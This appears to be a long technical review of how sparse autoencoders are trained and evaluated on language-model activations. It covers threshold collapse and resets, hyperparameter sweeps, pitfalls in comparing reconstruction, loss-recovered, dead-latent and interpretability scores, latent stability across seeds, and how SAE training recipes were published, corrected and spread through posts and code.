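The team examined the histories of all its saved runs at this site and trained 12 new ones. In the reported full-width runs, the code held the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 steps. Where training went wrong, the reconstruction error typically jumped 8 steps after the thresholds began to change. All 12 new runs, which didn't use resets, also collapsed, whether the thresholds were fixed for 80,000 steps, 40,000 steps or not at all, and whether the auxiliary loss had a weight of 1 or 0.3.

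At half width, 8 of 16 test runs with a starting threshold of 0.001 still collapsed without resets, and another 4 got clearly worse. With resets, all 48 full-length half-width runs were stable. Resets likely help because a dead latent's old thresholds no longer suit it once it has new weights. Anthropic's 2023 resampling procedure reset encoder biases for a similar reason.

The evidence for resets is weaker at full width. None of the 16 full-width runs with resets collapsed, but 4 got clearly worse, and the saved histories cover at most half of the planned training. The team hasn't yet tested every combination of width, starting threshold and resets.

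The paper's advice on starting thresholds is also inconsistent. In an ablation on Pythia-1B's MLP output, a starting threshold of 0.001 left 27% of latents dead, compared with 0.8% for the usual 0.1. The paper therefore recommends values between 0.1 and 1. Elsewhere, it recommends a small starting threshold with resets, based on results from the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. Resets might also prevent the dead latents on Pythia-1B, but the ablation didn't combine them with the small threshold.

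### What to sweep on a new model

A researcher should measure the activations at each site before choosing any settings, because their typical length, their mean and any tokens with extremely long activations determine which kind of scaling will work. Bloom wrote that on a new model he would keep his architecture, except perhaps the number of latents, but would expect to retune λ, the learning rate and the amount of data.

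Searching for the best settings at every layer and site is rarely practical. A model with 32 layers and three sites per layer has 96 places to train an SAE. Testing every combination of four values of λ, four learning rates and three seeds at each place would take 4,608 runs.

The learning rate is the easiest setting to tune with fewer runs. Once the activations are scaled, testing a few layers and sites should be enough to find a good rate, although the evidence for this comes mainly from GPT-2 small. These tests should cover at least two SAE widths and last as long as the final training. Otherwise, the researcher will have to extrapolate from rules that are uncertain at large widths.

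λ needs more coverage. Anthropic's results suggest that a value from a similar site should be within about a factor of two after scaling, but the robot models show that some layers differ more. Testing values over a tenfold range at each site would usually be enough to find the intended L0. A loss that targets L0 removes this search, but the researcher should still try several targets on a few layers.

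For designs with learned thresholds, researchers should test the starting values at every type of site, then train to full length with the chosen settings and several seeds. On SmolLM3-3B, there was no sign of the collapse in the first 80,000 steps, and an experiment with only one seed could have missed it. If the final settings differ between sites, the published recipe should list them for each site.

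## Which reported scores can be compared, and what they miss

Researchers settled most of the choices described so far by comparing scores. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both groups measured the same thing in the same way, and several common scores have more than one definition. There is also good evidence that an SAE can score higher than another and still have worse latents.

### Reconstruction error

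Raw squared errors are rarely comparable between papers because groups scale activations and average errors differently. Dividing an SAE's error by a baseline's error, computed the same way, removes both effects, but the result then depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues use the error of always predicting the mean activation. Dividing by the average squared length of the activations is equivalent to using a baseline that always predicts zero, which makes almost any SAE look good at a site with a large mean.

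Suppose the mean vector has length 9 and the activations vary around it by about 1, so their average squared length is about 82. An SAE with a squared error of 0.5 fails to reconstruct half of the variation between tokens. Its normalized MSE is 0.5 if the baseline always predicts the mean, but 0.006 if the baseline always predicts zero.

Gao and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare errors between SAEs of different widths, because a wider SAE can pass on more information at the same L0. The choice of which 32 latents are active can carry about 360 bits in an SAE with 32,768 latents and about 650 bits in one with 16 million. At the extreme, an SAE with a latent for every possible activation vector would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but be useless for interpretation. Errors on different language models aren't directly comparable either. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models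 needed more latents to reach the same error with 32 active.

### Loss recovered

OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to a baseline that zeroes the residual stream. Yet GPT-4 with this SAE in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues report both figures but prefer the second, because zeroing the residual stream is an easy baseline to beat.

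Both figures can be true because prediction loss falls slowly as compute grows. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.0 and would have had a loss of 2.2 with a tenth of the compute. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 13.1, an SAE that raises it to 2.2 recovers 98.2% of the loss, even though the result only matches the model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Google DeepMind's SAE for GPT-2 XL raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Zeroing the activations at that site raised it above 10, so the SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss. The team still didn't consider it particularly good, since most of its latents were dead. If zeroing had raised the loss by only 1, as it might for a single MLP layer, the same increase of 0.18 would have scored 82%. Percentages for the residual stream therefore can't be compared with percentages for an MLP, such as the 79% in *Towards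 Monosemanticity*.

The raw increase in loss avoids this problem but still depends on the language model and the test text. Karvonen and colleagues tested on 128-token passages and left out special tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages. The comparison with training compute is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of similar language models trained with different amounts of compute, which few outside groups have.

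### What counts as dead

The groups' cut-offs for calling a latent dead differ by a factor of about 100. The table shows how often each cut-off would misclassify a working latent that rarely fires as dead, assuming the latent fires independently on each token.

| Source | Dead if silent for | Fires once in 1 million tokens | Fires once in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench*, 2026 | 1 million samples | 37% | 90% |
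| Jermyn and Templeton, January 2024 | 2 million tokens | 14% | 82% |
| Anthropic, April 2024, and Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 12,500 steps of 8,192, about 102 million tokens | About 0% | Under 0.01% |

Suppose a fifth of an SAE's latents each fire on average once in 10 million tokens, and the rest fire often. About 16% of the SAE's latents are then dead by the January 2024 definition, 7% by Gao and colleagues' definition, and none by Bricken and colleagues'. Real latents tend to fire in bursts within a document, so long gaps between firings are more common than the table suggests.

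Dead latents usually don't count towards automated interpretability scores. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, one language model describes a latent from example passages, and a second uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. The code samples 1,000 latents that aren't dead, using activations on 2 million tokens. An SAE with 90% dead latents can therefore score as well as one with none. At least one other open-source scoring pipeline has dropped dead latents without recording how many.

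Anthropic's two tests from August 2024 exclude dead latents by design. In one, Claude has to identify which of two nearly identical sentences activates a latent, and the test uses only latents that fire on exactly one of them. In the other, Claude sees the strongest examples for two latents and has to match a new example to one of them. Dead latents can't be used in this test because they have no examples.

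### Why L0 can change when little else does

L0 counts a latent that fires at 0.02 the same as one that fires at 5. Suppose 28 latents fire at strength 1 and 12 fire at 0.02. If the 12 weak ones switch off, L0 falls 30%, from 40 to 28, while the sum of the activations falls by less than 1%.

Weak activations like these are the simplest explanation for why L0 fell by 30% in the results Anthropic reported in April 2024, while the error and the L1 term changed by less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't give a cause for the drop.

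Trade-off curves compare SAEs at equal L0, so a method can appear better just by removing weak activations that did little. Reporting a second L0 that ignores activations below a small threshold would show how much of the difference between methods comes from these weak activations.

### Testing latents on known concepts

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to check whether better trade-off curves go with more useful latents. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Besides loss recovered, automated interpretability and a test of removing knowledge from the model, these were:

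- **Sparse probing:** predicting a known property, such as the language of a text, from a few latents.
- **Absorption:** how often a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over part of its job. A latent for words starting with S might miss a few such words for this reason.
- **RAVEL:** whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language it thinks Parisians speak.
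- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, but did best on all five of these tests in the usual range of L0. A researcher who looked only at the trade-off between reconstruction and L0 would have rejected them. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design, but worsened absorption and usually SCR.

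All the designs used the same data, data order and learning rate. That makes the comparison easier to interpret, but some designs may have been better tuned than others because the shared learning rate suited them better.

### How reliable the tests are

Chanin later audited six of these tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and advised against using SCR and TPP. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. On synthetic data, SCR scored an SAE built from the true features lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

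Two of the five results in favour of Matryoshka SAEs are therefore weak evidence for the design, but *SynthSAEBench* also supports it. In that benchmark, where the true features are known, Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best despite their poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well when features overlapped more, apparently because they were fitting the overlaps.

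Chanin also deliberately broke some SAEs. One had its decoder vectors shuffled, so each latent added the wrong direction to the output. Another had random weights and a threshold tuned to give the same L0 as the real SAE.

| Test | Real SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, 113-dataset version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
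| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the first three tests because they depend only on when latents fire. The results with random weights show how high a meaningless score can be. In the automated interpretability test, 10 of the 14 passages for each latent are random text. If none of those 10 activated the latent, a judge that always predicted "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.79 is weaker than it seems.

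Small differences between scores can also be noise. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the test's random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The threshold was 0.008 for the larger version of sparse probing with five latents, 0.016 for automated interpretability, and 0.035 for the original sparse probing with one latent. For TPP with 50 latents, it was 0.083, almost as large as the score itself (0.094).

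Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. On several others, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### How the wrong latents can reconstruct better

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show why an SAE that has learned the wrong features can score better on a trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction than one with the correct features. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 on synthetic data made from 50 features, with an average of 11 active at once. Its latents were mixtures of features, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0.

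A smaller example shows how mixing features can lower the error. Features A and B are at right angles and have strength 1 when they appear. A appears alone on 10% of inputs, B alone on 10%, and both together on 10%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents match A and B exactly, the squared error is 0 when one feature appears alone and 1 when both appear, an average of 0.33 over the inputs that contain a feature. Turning A's latent about 32° towards B gives errors of 0.28 on A alone, 0 on B alone and 0.11 on both, an average of 0.13. This cuts the error by more than half, but the SAE no longer has a latent that matches A.

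Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct latents aren't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them wherever it starts. In their experiments, an L0 that was too low affected every latent, while one that was too high left many correct. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to the correct value of 11 still learned the true features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 didn't fully recover. This is another reason to start λ at zero and raise it, since L0 then approaches its final value from above.

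They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The toy results are convincing, but they depend on the data having a definite set of features and the SAE having a latent for each one. The evidence for a particular correct L0 is weaker on Gemma 2 2B, as described earlier. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 depended on the task. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, higher values reduced absorption, and 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise.

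### Searching for the best code with a fixed decoder

Google DeepMind's inference-time optimization, the search that Lewis Smith used in place of trained encoders, also favoured training at a higher L0. Its algorithm, gradient pursuit, works roughly as follows for each activation vector:

1. Find the decoder vector that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed.
2. Add it to the active set.
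3. Adjust the strengths of all the active latents to reduce the error.
4. Repeat until the set reaches the chosen size.

Decoder vectors trained at an L0 of 99 did best on the one-layer model, and Smith saw similar results at other sites and on larger models. Random decoder vectors did very badly, so the search alone can't explain the high scores. Gao and colleagues independently found that it was sometimes more efficient to train a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and keep only the strongest activations afterwards.

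When Smith inspected a few latents by hand, he saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the search and the original encoder. He also compared the two methods on one latent, with about 40 latents active per input. The methods agreed closely where the latent fired strongly, but their weak activations were barely correlated. It isn't clear whether those weak activations are noise or real features that the two methods detect differently. Either way, an L0 that includes them depends on the encoder as well as the decoder vectors.

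### Whether the same latents come back

If an SAE finds directions the language model uses, retraining it from different random weights should find most of them again. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. For each value of k, they trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on a billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if each of the other two SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder vector.

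| k | Dead | Fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens | Stable, out of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 69% | 21% | 3.4% |

Dead latents don't fully explain the collapse at k = 256, because only about 16% of the live latents were stable there. That figure matches a definition of "live" as having fired at least 100 times. If "live" included all the latents that weren't dead (31% of the total), the figure would be 11%.

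A k of 256 is also far higher than normal for an SAE, at half the number of dimensions in Pythia-70M's residual stream. These runs may have trained badly, because so many latents died despite AuxK and a matched start. The difference between k = 64 and k = 128 is a better guide to ordinary SAEs. Lim and colleagues also cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which raising k improved the explained variance but left fewer latents stable, another case where reconstruction and a different test of quality gave conflicting results.

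This and the advice to train at a higher L0 can both be right, because too high an L0 also mixes features. The best value may also differ between models such as Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, which is about 30 times larger.

Training length also affects how stable latents are. With k = 64, 15% of the latents that Lim and colleagues could clearly label were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. An ablation that stops after 50 or 100 million tokens may therefore compare latents that would mostly differ in another run.

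All the SAEs saw the data in the same order, which probably made them agree more. Agreement also doesn't show that a latent is correct. The ultralow-density latents in Nanda's two SAEs agreed closely, for example, but were probably a by-product of training. If mixing two features reduces the training loss at a low L0, SAEs from different seeds may well learn the same mixture.

### The case for reconstruction scores

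Despite these problems, reconstruction scores are useful for finding failed runs. They need no labelled concepts, and researchers can track them throughout training. Karvonen and colleagues' basic scores took 9 minutes per SAE on one consumer GPU, compared with 110 minutes for the whole suite. The collapsed SAEs on SmolLM3-3B had negative explained variance, a clear sign of failure. Reconstruction error would also reveal the shuffled decoder, which sparse probing and automated interpretability did not detect.

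Chanin found that no other measure separated training runs as clearly and consistently as mean squared error. Mean squared error is therefore sensitive to small changes, but a run with lower error doesn't necessarily have better latents.

Anthropic argued in August 2024 that the training loss of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tracked interpretability. It varied the width and training length of ordinary L1 SAEs and found three interpretability measures that improved as the loss fell. But the team chose those measures from a larger set because they agreed with the loss, so the agreement is weak evidence that the loss is a good guide to interpretability. The result supports, at most, using the loss to tune one SAE design.

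The same update used the three measures to compare newer designs, all of which beat the ordinary SAE. One of them used the tanh penalty and no longer produced unusual numbers of frequent, uninterpretable latents. The differences between the newer designs were too small for the tests to detect, and Anthropic suggested choosing between them on other grounds, such as ease of use.

It makes sense to use reconstruction and L0 to reject failed runs and narrow the settings, then compare the remaining SAEs with other tests. Anthropic made a similar point in April 2024. It called the loss a useful proxy but warned that the link between low loss and useful latents might break down at scale, so people still needed to inspect the latents.

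### What a paper should report

At a minimum, a paper that compares SAEs should give:

- **Reconstruction:** normalized MSE on held-out text, with its baseline, the scaling of the activations and any excluded tokens.
- **Prediction loss:** the language model's original loss, its loss with the SAE and its loss with the site zeroed. Readers can then calculate both loss recovered and the raw increase.
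- **Sparsity:** results at several values of L0, including some above the intended one, and a count that ignores very weak activations.
- **Dead latents:** their share, the number of tokens behind it and a histogram of firing rates, so that readers can apply a different cut-off.
- **Interpretability:** how many latents were eligible for scoring, how the code sampled them, and the score of an SAE with random weights.
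- **Variation:** at least three training seeds for each method, with the spread of the scores and the share of latents that recur.
- **Training:** the full recipe for both the new method and the baseline, including how many settings the researchers tried for each.

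## How training recipes became public

Bricken and colleagues published their 2023 recipe in the appendix of a long paper. Most changes over the next fifteen months came out less formally, in Anthropic's updates, forum posts, comments under those posts, and code. Researchers could use new advice within days, but they often had to work out for themselves whether it was still current and how well anyone had tested it.

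### Results for a lab meeting

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its papers and its shorter Circuits Updates on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. At the top of each update, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks "at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". This notice was already in use in May 2023, five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and had the same wording in June 2026. The team says it expects to publish more about some items, while others are minor points that will probably never become papers. It doesn't label which are which, so readers can't tell whether a piece of training advice will ever be tested more fully.

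This informality suited a small field. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, and its own team had 17 people. Many readers trained SAEs themselves and could try a suggestion immediately. Bloom had heard about ghost gradients only the week before he released his GPT-2 SAEs on 2 February 2024.

Google DeepMind began publishing similar posts in April 2024 and credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. Its team also compared its posts to a lab meeting and said it expected to be wrong about at least some of the results. Where possible, it stated how confident it was in each result and what evidence it had.

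Both teams also reported failures that might never have become papers. Google DeepMind trained SAEs on models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into transformer weights, so that researchers know what the model computes. The team compressed these models to create superposition, ran into various difficulties, and concluded that it might be very hard to compress a model without changing its underlying algorithm.

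In January 2024, Anthropic described applying SAE-like methods to small networks that classify handwritten digits. The team hoped to find an "elbow", a point beyond which adding latents hardly reduced the reconstruction error, but didn't find one. Its February report on the tanh penalty was probably more useful to people training SAEs, because the team warned them about a change that looked good on the usual scores.

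Anthropic also used the updates to review other people's work. In March 2024, it discussed a paper that used SAEs on a model trained to play the board game Othello. The SAEs had about 60 to 100 active latents per input, although the activations had only 128 dimensions. In the team's experience, weak activations in such SAEs tend to mix unrelated things, so it suggested trying sparser SAEs. Anthropic also publishes outside comments on its own papers, including some from people who reviewed early drafts, and the January update listed recent comments that readers might have missed.

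### From October 2023 to January 2025

Outside Anthropic, much of the practical advice came with code. Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released their dictionary_learning library in December 2023 with the post *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, in which they suggested that late resampling had left their L0 too high. The table lists the main public changes to SAE recipes over this period. Anthropic dates its updates only by month.

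| Date | Who | Published or adopted | Corrected, withdrawn or set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Resampling, decoder vectors of length 1, pre-encoder bias started at the geometric median | |
| October 2023 | Nanda | Replication, with code and trained SAEs | |
| December 2023 | Marks and Mueller | Training code, with a learning-rate warm-up at the start | |
| 21 December 2023 | Conmy | Warm-up after each resample | |
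| January 2024 | Anthropic | Ghost gradients | Resampling, as the preferred method |
| 2 February 2024 | Bloom | 12 SAEs and training code | Error in the ghost-gradient code, by the next day |
| 7 February 2024 | Marks and Mueller | Better SAEs | Wrong reconstruction errors in the December post |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Beta1 at 0, pruning, decoder vectors of length 1 or less, no pre-encoder bias | Bug in its ghost-gradient code; tanh penalty |
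| March 2024 | Anthropic | | Ghost gradients, beta1 at 0, pruning |
| 19 April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Rescaled ghost gradients, beta1 at 0 | |
| April 2024 | Anthropic | Free decoder lengths with a weighted penalty, scaled activations, gradual rise in λ, learning-rate decay | Resampling |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | TopK SAEs with AuxK and a matched start, with code | |
| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | JumpReLU settings and more than 400 SAEs | |
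| January 2025 | Anthropic | JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, starting biases set from data, pre-act loss | Starting range of the decoder weights, at an unstated later date |

### Old advice withdrawn before the new advice was out

In March 2024, Anthropic withdrew three recommendations and said it would publish the changes that had replaced them once it had "vetted them further". It published the new recipe in April. The updates are dated only by month, so the gap could have been anything from a few days to almost two months.

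In the meantime, outsiders had trouble knowing what to do. Anthropic had said that ghost gradients, pruning and the beta1 setting no longer helped after it made other changes, including bug fixes. A group without those changes couldn't conclude that ghost gradients were useless in its own code. Such a group could return to resampling, but that worked poorly for very large SAEs. Google DeepMind's tests of ghost gradients and beta1 would have helped, but they didn't come out until 19 April.

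Anthropic could have listed the new changes in March with a warning that it was still testing them. The lab-meeting notice seems designed for such unfinished results. But withdrawing the old advice early was better than leaving it up for another month, because people like Bloom were adding the team's suggestions to shared code within days.

### What code makes explicit

A written recipe can leave open a choice that has to be made in code. For example, Bricken and colleagues printed a sum in their loss formula but described a mean. SAELens gives most training choices a named setting, which can resolve ambiguities in other people's recipes. In Anthropic's January 2025 update, a starting value of 0.1 could mean either the JumpReLU threshold or its logarithm, and the example in the SAELens guide sets the initial threshold to 0.1.

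That shows how the SAELens developers interpreted the recipe, but they may have had to guess like everyone else. The same example sets the sparsity coefficient to 5, lower than either value in Anthropic's update. The guide doesn't explain the difference, and readers can't learn the reason from the code alone.

Code also supplies defaults for settings the user doesn't choose. A BatchTopK SAE in SAELens has an average of 100 active latents unless the user picks another number. The developers warn that their default settings may not be best for real SAEs and that the documentation may change often. Researchers who report only that they used the defaults therefore also need to give the library version.

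Developers can help by listing where they depart from the original paper. SAELens does this for Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time. Its version adds a decoder bias and, by default, limits the number of steps to the number of input dimensions. According to the guide, users can match the original paper by setting the limit to the number of latents. In the guide's example, with 1,024 dimensions and 16,384 latents, that limit is 16 times the default. In 2023, Marks and Mueller similarly wrote that they followed Anthropic's paper except for a smaller store of activations and a warm-up at the start.

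Recipes also spread as people borrowed code. Gao and colleagues released their code along with SAEs for open models, and the research group EleutherAI based its sparsify library on their recipe. According to its README, the *Language Model SAEs* training library took inspiration for its configuration and some training details from Bloom's mats_sae_training project, which later became SAELens. Borrowing code saves a lot of work, but it makes agreement between libraries weaker evidence that either is correct, because one may have copied the other's mistakes.

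Separate implementations can also share a mistake when the written description is easy to misread. *A note on ghost grads* reports the same misplaced bias in a couple of them. Sample code from Anthropic would probably have prevented the error.

### How quickly people found mistakes

Bloom's release is the clearest example of public code helping to catch errors. His SAEs scored well, so the results alone gave no reason to suspect a problem, but a reader found the error in his ghost-gradient code overnight. Anthropic's ghost-gradient code had a different bug, but Anthropic had published the method as a list of steps, without code, so readers learned about the bug only when the team found it and chose to report it.

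Other mistakes took longer to correct. Marks and Mueller's original post gave reconstruction errors that were much too high. The post was online by 21 December 2023, when Conmy linked to it, and the correction is dated 7 February 2024, so the wrong figures stayed up for more than six weeks. Conmy's post still overstates how many training tokens Anthropic used.

Comments sometimes also improved the code. Marks and Mueller's library at first warmed up the learning rate only at the start of training. Conmy asked whether they warmed it up again after resampling, which he had found helpful, and Marks replied that he had since added this.

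Someone also asked in the same comments about latents that fired very often, which had raised L0 to 175 in one SAE. Marks proposed removing the most frequent latents until L0 fell below 40, and predicted that about 72% of the loss would be recovered. He removed 2,041 latents, and the loss recovered fell from 90.2% to 77.9%. Readers could see both his prediction and how far off it was, which papers rarely show.

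### Posts that change in place

Editing a post corrects it quickly but can leave it inconsistent. After finding that his ghost gradients hadn't worked, Bloom added two notes at the top of his post and revised parts of the text. Further down, he still writes that the share of dead latents is far lower than one could get without ghost gradients. Someone who followed a link to that part of the page could accept the conclusion he had withdrawn.

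Comments can also go out of date when the post above them changes. Marks reported a reconstruction error of 0.27 after removing the frequent latents, and noted that this was worse than for their wider SAE. The corrected table gives 0.044 for that SAE. Readers can't tell from the page whether Marks calculated the 0.27 before the February correction. If so, the two numbers aren't comparable.

Anthropic handles corrections differently, leaving the old text in place and adding a notice above it so readers can see what it originally recommended. The notices on ghost gradients, beta1 and pruning link to the March update but include neither a date nor a description of the change. The notice about the decoder's starting range is also undated, but it is more useful because it shows the wrong formula next to the right one. People who had already copied the wrong range would have had to revisit the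 page to learn of the error.

The notices also don't cover all the advice that was later replaced. In February 2024, Anthropic recommended limiting decoder vectors to a length of 1 or less. It removed the limit in April, but the February page has no notice about this, and the April page doesn't direct readers to the January 2025 recipe. Readers can reach any of these pages through search engines or citations, which may explain why an October 2026 paper still listed ghost gradients among the effective remedies for dead latents.

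### What papers add, and how long they take

Google DeepMind's April 2024 post mentioned a forthcoming paper on a new SAE design. The preprint, which described the gated SAE, came out later that month. The peer-reviewed version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS in December. Its title differs from the preprint's, so a reader could easily mistake the two versions for separate work. By December the team had moved on to JumpReLU, which it used for the Gemma Scope SAEs in August.

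A practitioner who waited for peer review in 2024 would therefore have been using methods that their inventors had already replaced. The paper did include material that the updates usually lacked, such as ablations and human ratings of the latents. But this material was already in the preprint, so it came from the decision to write a full paper, not from the reviewers.

Submitted papers can also leave out parts of the recipe. Wieciech and colleagues submitted a paper in 2026 without the starting thresholds, which readers needed to understand why some of the SAEs collapsed. A later appendix gives them for each model and site. The paper is otherwise much more thorough than the ones from 2023, and includes the batch size, the number of steps and the share of training during which the thresholds stay fixed. It also reports that the experiments took about 4,200 hours on cloud machines, including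 failed runs. Bricken and colleagues wrote that finding good settings had taken a great deal of work, but gave no such figure.

The case for posting early is strongest when the work would otherwise go unpublished. Conmy wrote that he was publishing his notes "messily rather than not at all". He acknowledged the weaknesses of his evidence and linked to his code and training curves. One commenter thought this combination of advice, detailed results and code was about ten times as useful as the usual way of reporting such findings.

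The main risk is that nobody has checked the claims. Huben, for example, warned in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he hadn't asked Anthropic for feedback and might have misrepresented its work. This risk matters less when readers can easily check a claim themselves. Anyone with a single GPU could test a learning-rate warm-up on a small model, but very few people outside the large companies could test whether a recipe still works with several million latents. Claims about training at that scale needed published ablations the most, and Anthropic released its April 2024 recipe without them.

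### Documentation since 2025

By late 2025, papers had become the standard references for training SAEs. In his November notes, Stevens names OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* as the best guides. Both groups also released trained SAEs, which readers can use to check their understanding of the recipe.

Anthropic's updates now sometimes summarize longer papers. The June 2026 update describes SAEs trained on the average activation across one turn of a conversation, which leaves far fewer active latents to read than an SAE that handles each token separately. A language model judge chose the new latents as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten, its accuracy was 74% with the new latents and 95% with ordinary ones. The post names the model, layer and dataset, and refers readers to the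 full paper for more details and experiments.

Shared tools have made trained SAEs easier to inspect. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse SAE latents, released its code and 4 terabytes of data in March 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. In August 2026 it announced a standardized engine for running interpretability methods. Such tools let readers check what a latent responds to, but training the same SAE again still requires its original settings.

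Current guidance on reproducibility is mostly practical. Chanin's 2026 audit gives the smallest differences in test scores that researchers should trust. SAELens saves each SAE's settings in a file, and its developers encourage newcomers to start from an existing SAE's settings. They also tell users to log every real training run, including its reconstruction error, sparsity and number of dead latents.

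Researchers can use training logs to answer questions they hadn't thought of when the run started. Wieciech and colleagues, for example, used their saved training histories to find out when their SAEs had collapsed, which they could not have learned from the final scores alone.
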